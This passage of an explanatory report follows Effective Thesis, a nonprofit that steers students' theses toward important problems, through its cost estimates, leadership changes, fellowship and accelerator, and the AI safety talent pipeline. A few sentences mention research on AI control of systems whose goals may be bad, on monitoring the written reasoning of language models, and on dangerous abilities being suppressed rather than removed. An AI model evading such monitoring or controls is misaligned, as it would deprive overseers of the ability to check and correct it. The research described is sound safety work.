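| Unfinished theses are already in the count | 45 | $3,600 | 22 | $7,350 |
| Non-respondents had no successes | 27 | $5,900 | 13 | $12,250 |
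| Only the observed cases are real | 9 | $17,800 | 4 | $36,700 |

The last row is surely too pessimistic, because some people must have benefited without telling anyone. Readers could use the website without signing up for anything, as Karolina Sarek did when she found Charity Science Health through it. She later co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities. The team thought it had undercounted for this reason and therefore called its cost per long-term case an upper bound, but that follows only if the 71 long-term cases are sound.

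The team assumed that a long-term case meant a couple of extra years of research on an important problem, worth at least ten times what it had cost. Even at $12,250, two years of good research would be cheap. The larger uncertainty is whether Effective Thesis caused those years of research, since the evaluation relies mainly on students' own guesses about what they would otherwise have done. Effective Thesis could have made at least a rough comparison by following up applicants it had been unable to coach, although those students may have been less promising from the start.

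### The search for a new director

Under the team's August 2022 plans, expanding every existing service as far as possible would have taken about $650,000 a year and nine full-time staff. Adding all the new projects the team was considering could have brought the budget to $1,366,000.

In March 2023 Effective Thesis advertised for an executive director to replace Janků. The salary was $80,000 to $90,000 a year, compared with a full-time equivalent of $34,800 for the half-time job he had advertised in 2020. The new director would take charge of strategy and fundraising, revise the organisation's explanation of how its activities lead to impact, and assess that impact every six months. Hultsch, Kathuria and Janků would recommend a candidate to a board of directors that the organisation was still forming.

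The advertisement also made the director responsible for securing long-term funding. This was a difficult time to depend on the EAIF. Later in 2023, Barnes and Zhang warned that, at the current rate of donations, the fund would have to forgo over the next six months about $3.5 million of grants it considered worth making.

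## New leadership, new programmes and the AI safety talent pipeline, 2023–2026

Joel Christoph was the new director from July 2023 to August 2024. The organisation had shrunk considerably since advertising the job. Christoph wrote on Manifund, a website where people can fund charitable projects, that it had the equivalent of 5.5 full-time staff until mid-2023, when a funding shortage cut that to 1.75. He had enough money to run it until late 2024. Effective Thesis listed two colleagues beside him, Hana McMahon-Cole as director of content and Conor Spence as director of research. Most of the animal welfare projects moved to Vegan Thesis, a separate organisation that Effective Thesis had helped to found.

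Christoph raised $500 on Manifund for the databases of research questions. Effective Thesis had spent about $60,000 per full-time post in the year to June 2022, so 1.75 posts would have needed roughly $105,000 a year. Christoph had told a potential donor that extra funding would determine whether a well-developed public database was created at all. The team later put four databases online without that extra funding.

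By late 2024 the organisation had also stopped taking applications for coaching, its main service since 2018. Effective Thesis' *1-on-1 Coaching* attributes this to "capacity constraints". The organisation sent students to its online community, a chatbot and a list of outside coaches, including AI Safety Quest, which offers free advice calls to people interested in AI safety. The explanation is believable because, although volunteers gave the advice, somebody still had to handle the applications, so the shortage was probably of staff rather than advisers. In 2025 students could again apply for mentoring, which ranged from a single call to monthly calls, according to Effective Thesis' *Key Services*.

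McMahon-Cole took over leadership from Christoph. Christine PX Tan is now executive director. Tan must have started after August 2024, but Effective Thesis gives no start date in the staff profile.

In late 2026 Effective Thesis lists five people besides Tan. Annika Martin runs operations, Alex Parry leads the accelerator, Ayushmaan Sharma works on strategy, Nicolas Martino on outreach and Juliane Aspasia Walther on programmes. At least four of the five have been through its programmes. Some of the posts are part-time or temporary. In spring 2026, Effective Thesis' *Join our team* advertised for a programme lead to work 25 to 32 hours a week as a contractor, presumably the job Parry now has.

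Janků is one of five board members. The others are Sven Herrmann, who works on AI governance at The Future Society; Jérémy Andréoletti of the GPAI Policy Lab; Julia Michaels of the Center for Public University Transformation; and Vegard Beyer, a co-founder of Future Matters. An earlier board, listed in Effective Thesis' *Meet our team*, included Dewi Erwan, a co-founder of BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers on problems such as AI safety.

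It is less clear who has paid for the recovery. Effective Thesis named the EAIF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "some smaller donors" as funders on an earlier version of its mission page, without amounts or dates. The first two had already given money by 2021, so the list doesn't show who has supported the programmes since the cuts.

### What the totals count

Effective Thesis now reports that it has supported more than 2,000 students and coached 500, and that it has 165 expert advisers. It has described the 2,000 as students it "directly supported" across all its services, but has not explained how much help a student must have received to be counted.

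Christoph wrote on Manifund that more than 2,000 students had received one-to-one coaching. In an appeal for donations after he had left, he put the number at over 500. The lower figure is much more plausible, because Janků's published figures, which run to June 2022 with a gap in early 2020, add up to 752 applications for coaching, and many of those applicants never received any.

The organisation has also used the figure of 30 countries to mean different things. Effective Thesis' *Success Stories* describes them as countries where students' research "has been implemented". The earlier mission page described them as countries where the research had been disseminated. The organisation now describes them only as countries "reached", which is the weakest and most believable of the three claims.

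### The fellowship and the accelerator

The fellowship, which began in 2025, is the current programme closest to the founders' original idea. Fellows apply for a particular project that staff have vetted, rather than picking a question from a catalogue, and work on it with a mentor from a partner organisation or university. Applicants complete a test task and talk to staff, and the mentor then interviews those who pass.

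The accelerator is for students who are still choosing a topic and a career. It grew out of the four-week generalist fellowship of 2025, or at least closely resembles it. Participants compare research directions and write a "theory of change", an account of how the research is supposed to lead to some benefit. They should finish with a thesis proposal and a career plan.

| | Generalist fellowship (2025) | Accelerator (2026) | Fellowship (2026) |
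|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Still choosing a topic or career | Still choosing, with an area of interest | Applying for a specific project |
| Length | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 2–3 months |
| Hours a week | 7–10 | 3–8 | 8–10 |
| Total hours | 28–40 | 24–64 | about 70–130 |
| Main support | Group discussions and projects | Weekly group led by staff or a trained peer | Outside mentor, with check-ins from staff |

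All the programmes are free, and fellows are generally unpaid. The accelerator lasts twice as long as its predecessor but involves a similar total amount of work. Effective Thesis' *Make your thesis matter* lists accelerator cohorts planned for January to March, June to July and October to December 2026. It also lists fellowships planned for spring, summer and winter, with the summer one due to start on 15 July. Students can also book individual advising, now mainly with staff, who introduce them to outside experts where relevant.

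Even at its longest, the fellowship covers less than half the hours of a typical master's thesis, though Effective Thesis reports that some fellows and mentors have continued for more than six months.

In 2025 the fellowship was for students who would use the project as their final-year thesis. It now also accepts independent projects, recent graduates and people early in their careers. This widens the pool of applicants but weakens the founders' argument about what participants give up, since a graduate doing an independent project sacrifices free time or paid work.

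Effective Thesis reported that the accelerator's previous cohort gave it 9.5 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it, but didn't say how many people answered. The rating suggests that they enjoyed the course, though it doesn't show whether the course affected their theses.

Volunteer campus directors, usually students or recent graduates, run some of the accelerator groups. Each spends four to five hours a week leading four to six people at their own university or online. Effective Thesis profiles nine directors, seven of whom mention an interest in AI or its governance. Shafira Noh, who is writing a master's thesis on compute governance in Southeast Asia, led a group on AI safety in that region.

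Some of the directors are in places Janků wanted to reach in 2020, far from the most famous universities. Noh works in Southeast Asia, Barbara Kayondo lectures in Uganda and Adebayo Mubarak organises a student group in Nigeria. But six of the nine help run effective altruism groups, so this way of recruiting probably still favours people who already know the movement. The 2022 evaluation found the same problem with coaching.

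### The AI projects

For its 2025 fellowships, Effective Thesis offered AI projects on nuclear risk, geopolitics and compute governance (governing AI through the chips and data centres it depends on). The mentors came from MIRI, Uppsala University and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. One fellow, Joseph Getto, works with Sophia Hatz at Uppsala on how the language of a prompt affects whether language models escalate to nuclear weapons in simulated war games.

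Effective Thesis doesn't give years in its list of fellows, so it is hard to separate the 2026 projects from earlier ones. The list has 45 names, 41 with some description of a project. Sixteen of those projects (39%) concern AI, which is close to the 37% of applicants who named one of the two AI fields in 2019. The 39% covers a broader range of work, though, because it includes three projects on the economic effects of AI and two on AI and animals.

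Three fellows are working on compute governance. Hamda Aden is studying how to make it verifiable and enforceable, and Risa Koyanagi is looking at a market in permits for computing power, weighted by risk. Heera Sharma is tracking a code of practice for the most advanced AI systems.

Only two of the projects are clearly technical safety research. Vaidehi Bulusu is using mechanistic interpretability to study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's output even though the text seems unrelated to them. The other project is about AI control (preventing an AI system from doing harm even if its goals are bad) for systems that use graphical interfaces.

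The preference for governance makes sense for part-time, unpaid fellows. A student can research permits or arms control from documents at home, while experiments on advanced models often need computing power and close technical supervision. As a result, the fellowship can currently add more to the supply of governance researchers than of alignment researchers.

### Janků's work on research and AI

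Janků directed Effective Thesis for six years. He has also worked at the Czech Science Foundation, where he evaluated the effects of research funding programmes and designed new ones. He started a doctorate in the sociology of science at Charles University in Prague, where he tried to measure how researchers become independent and explore new subjects. Effective Thesis had left open the closely related question of how much a scientist's first topic limits what they study later.

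His profile on the Effective Thesis board page still lists both positions as current. The Centre for Future Generations' page, *David Janků*, lists them as past positions and describes him as an advanced AI researcher. The centre is a think tank in Brussels, and Janků works from Brno.

His main argument there is that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe. *We have no science of safe AI*, by Janků, Reddel and colleagues, begins with the question of how safe is safe enough. Regulators usually set a standard for each use of a product, so a medical device has to meet a higher one than a toy. This doesn't work well for a general-purpose model, which can both correct spelling and help to design an aircraft. The report therefore recommends basing the standard on what a system could do, even if its developer never releases it. By that standard, a drone built for family photos that can also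 carry heavy loads should face the same scrutiny as a military one.

Developers could try to meet such a standard with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. They would first argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe. Once that was no longer true, they would have to show that their controls were strong enough, or that the system could be trusted despite its abilities. For much more powerful systems, they might have to rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

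Janků and his co-authors think current methods can't support strong claims of this kind. They consider it useful to train models on human feedback, test them for dangerous abilities and do interpretability research, but argue that current methods often suppress a dangerous ability without removing it. They also accuse the industry of spending far too little on safety and of presenting gains in capability as safety progress. They propose that governments fund independent research and set rigorous standards.

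The proposed standard would have regulators match safety requirements to a system's capabilities, which they can only do by measuring those capabilities. The paper counts capability tests among the methods with fundamental limitations, so a cautious regulator would have to assume that a system could do more than the tests found. This strengthens the paper's case for research, but makes the standard hard to apply before that research has succeeded.

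The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (2025) proposes an institution to do some of that research. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, including Janků, want European governments and trusted partners to create a public laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI. It would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. Programme directors would have considerable freedom in funding outside teams, as they do at the American research agency ARPA, and in-house teams would handle work that needs close collaboration or tight security. Member countries would keep ultimate control.

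The laboratory is also meant to eventually be capable of advancing the world's most powerful AI systems. This is a risk if, as Janků's other report argues, competition between companies and countries leads them to put speed ahead of safety. A well-governed public laboratory could make AI safer, but it could also become another competitor.

Janků is the first-named author of a Q&A accompanying *Beyond the AI Hype* (2025), a report by the Centre for Future Generations. The report concedes that some AI companies are overvalued and that many firms exaggerate their use of AI, but concludes that dismissing the technology as hype would be a mistake. It cites AI's real abilities, growing revenue and much shorter forecasts, such as a shift in forecasters' estimate for the first general AI system from around 2050 to 2031. If AI could transform society within years, the report argues, policymakers have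 little time to influence it. The same reasoning raises doubts about training researchers through university degrees, which take years to complete.

### A place in the talent pipeline

People usually become AI safety researchers through a sequence of courses, mentoring, fellowships and jobs, often called the talent pipeline. Introductory courses, which come near the start, teach a set syllabus about the field. The accelerator has a similar format, with worksheets and a weekly discussion, but it teaches students to choose between problems, so someone could complete it with a good proposal about shrimp welfare and know little about alignment.

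Full-time research fellowships come later in the pipeline. MATS, for example, pays people to work on AI safety for several months with an established researcher. Effective Thesis fellows also have a mentor, but they are usually unpaid and do in two or three months what a full-time researcher could do in two or three weeks. That is enough time to find out whether the work suits them and perhaps to produce something to show a later employer, but few people could become capable alignment researchers in that time.

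People combine these programmes. Mubarak took two AI safety courses, one on governance and one on ethics and society, before becoming a campus director. Arjun Yadav, another director, leads AI Safety Manchester and has studied whether people can monitor the reasoning that open language models write out. Effective Thesis may be most useful to students like these when they know the basics, still have a degree to finish and want their thesis to help them build a career in the field.

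A thesis is a good opportunity for such a student because it uses time they already have to spend on their degree, and they don't have to leave their course as they might for a full-time fellowship. Effective Thesis also takes students from any discipline. This matters more for governance than for alignment, because a lawyer or an economist may have useful skills but never have considered studying AI.

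There is little evidence that this route produces AI safety researchers. In its call for campus directors, Effective Thesis says former students have gone on to work at institutions including MIT, the Institute for Progress and Anthropic. It doesn't say how many, which jobs they do or what help they had received, which could have been anything from an hour of coaching to a year of supervision.

One identifiable example is Tao Burga, who wrote a thesis on AI in nuclear command and control. Effective Thesis congratulated him on the EA Forum and said it had supported the work. The topic is clearly relevant, but Effective Thesis didn't explain in the message what its support changed.

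More mentors would help, but they are hard to find. The fellowship needs people who know the subject and have time for a student. Someone who can supervise alignment research could usually spend that time on their own research. Peer-led accelerator groups are much easier to add. A campus director can help a student think through a career plan, but may not be able to tell whether an alignment proposal is sound.

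Theses also take a long time to complete. For its 2025 specialist fellowship, Effective Thesis recommended applying before 1 July 2025 for projects that students would submit as theses in the 2026–27 academic year. An organisation that proposed a question that summer might wait almost two years for an answer. That delay may be acceptable for a thesis on the history of arms control, but a study of a particular language model could be out of date before the student submits it.

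The delay matters even more for careers. A student who writes a master's thesis in 2026–27 and then spends four or five years on a doctorate will finish in 2031 or 2032, about when the forecasters in *Beyond the AI Hype* expected general AI to arrive. If the forecasters are roughly right, Effective Thesis can do more for AI safety by helping students produce useful work during their degrees, or move into jobs soon afterwards, than by redirecting the long academic careers its founders had in mind.
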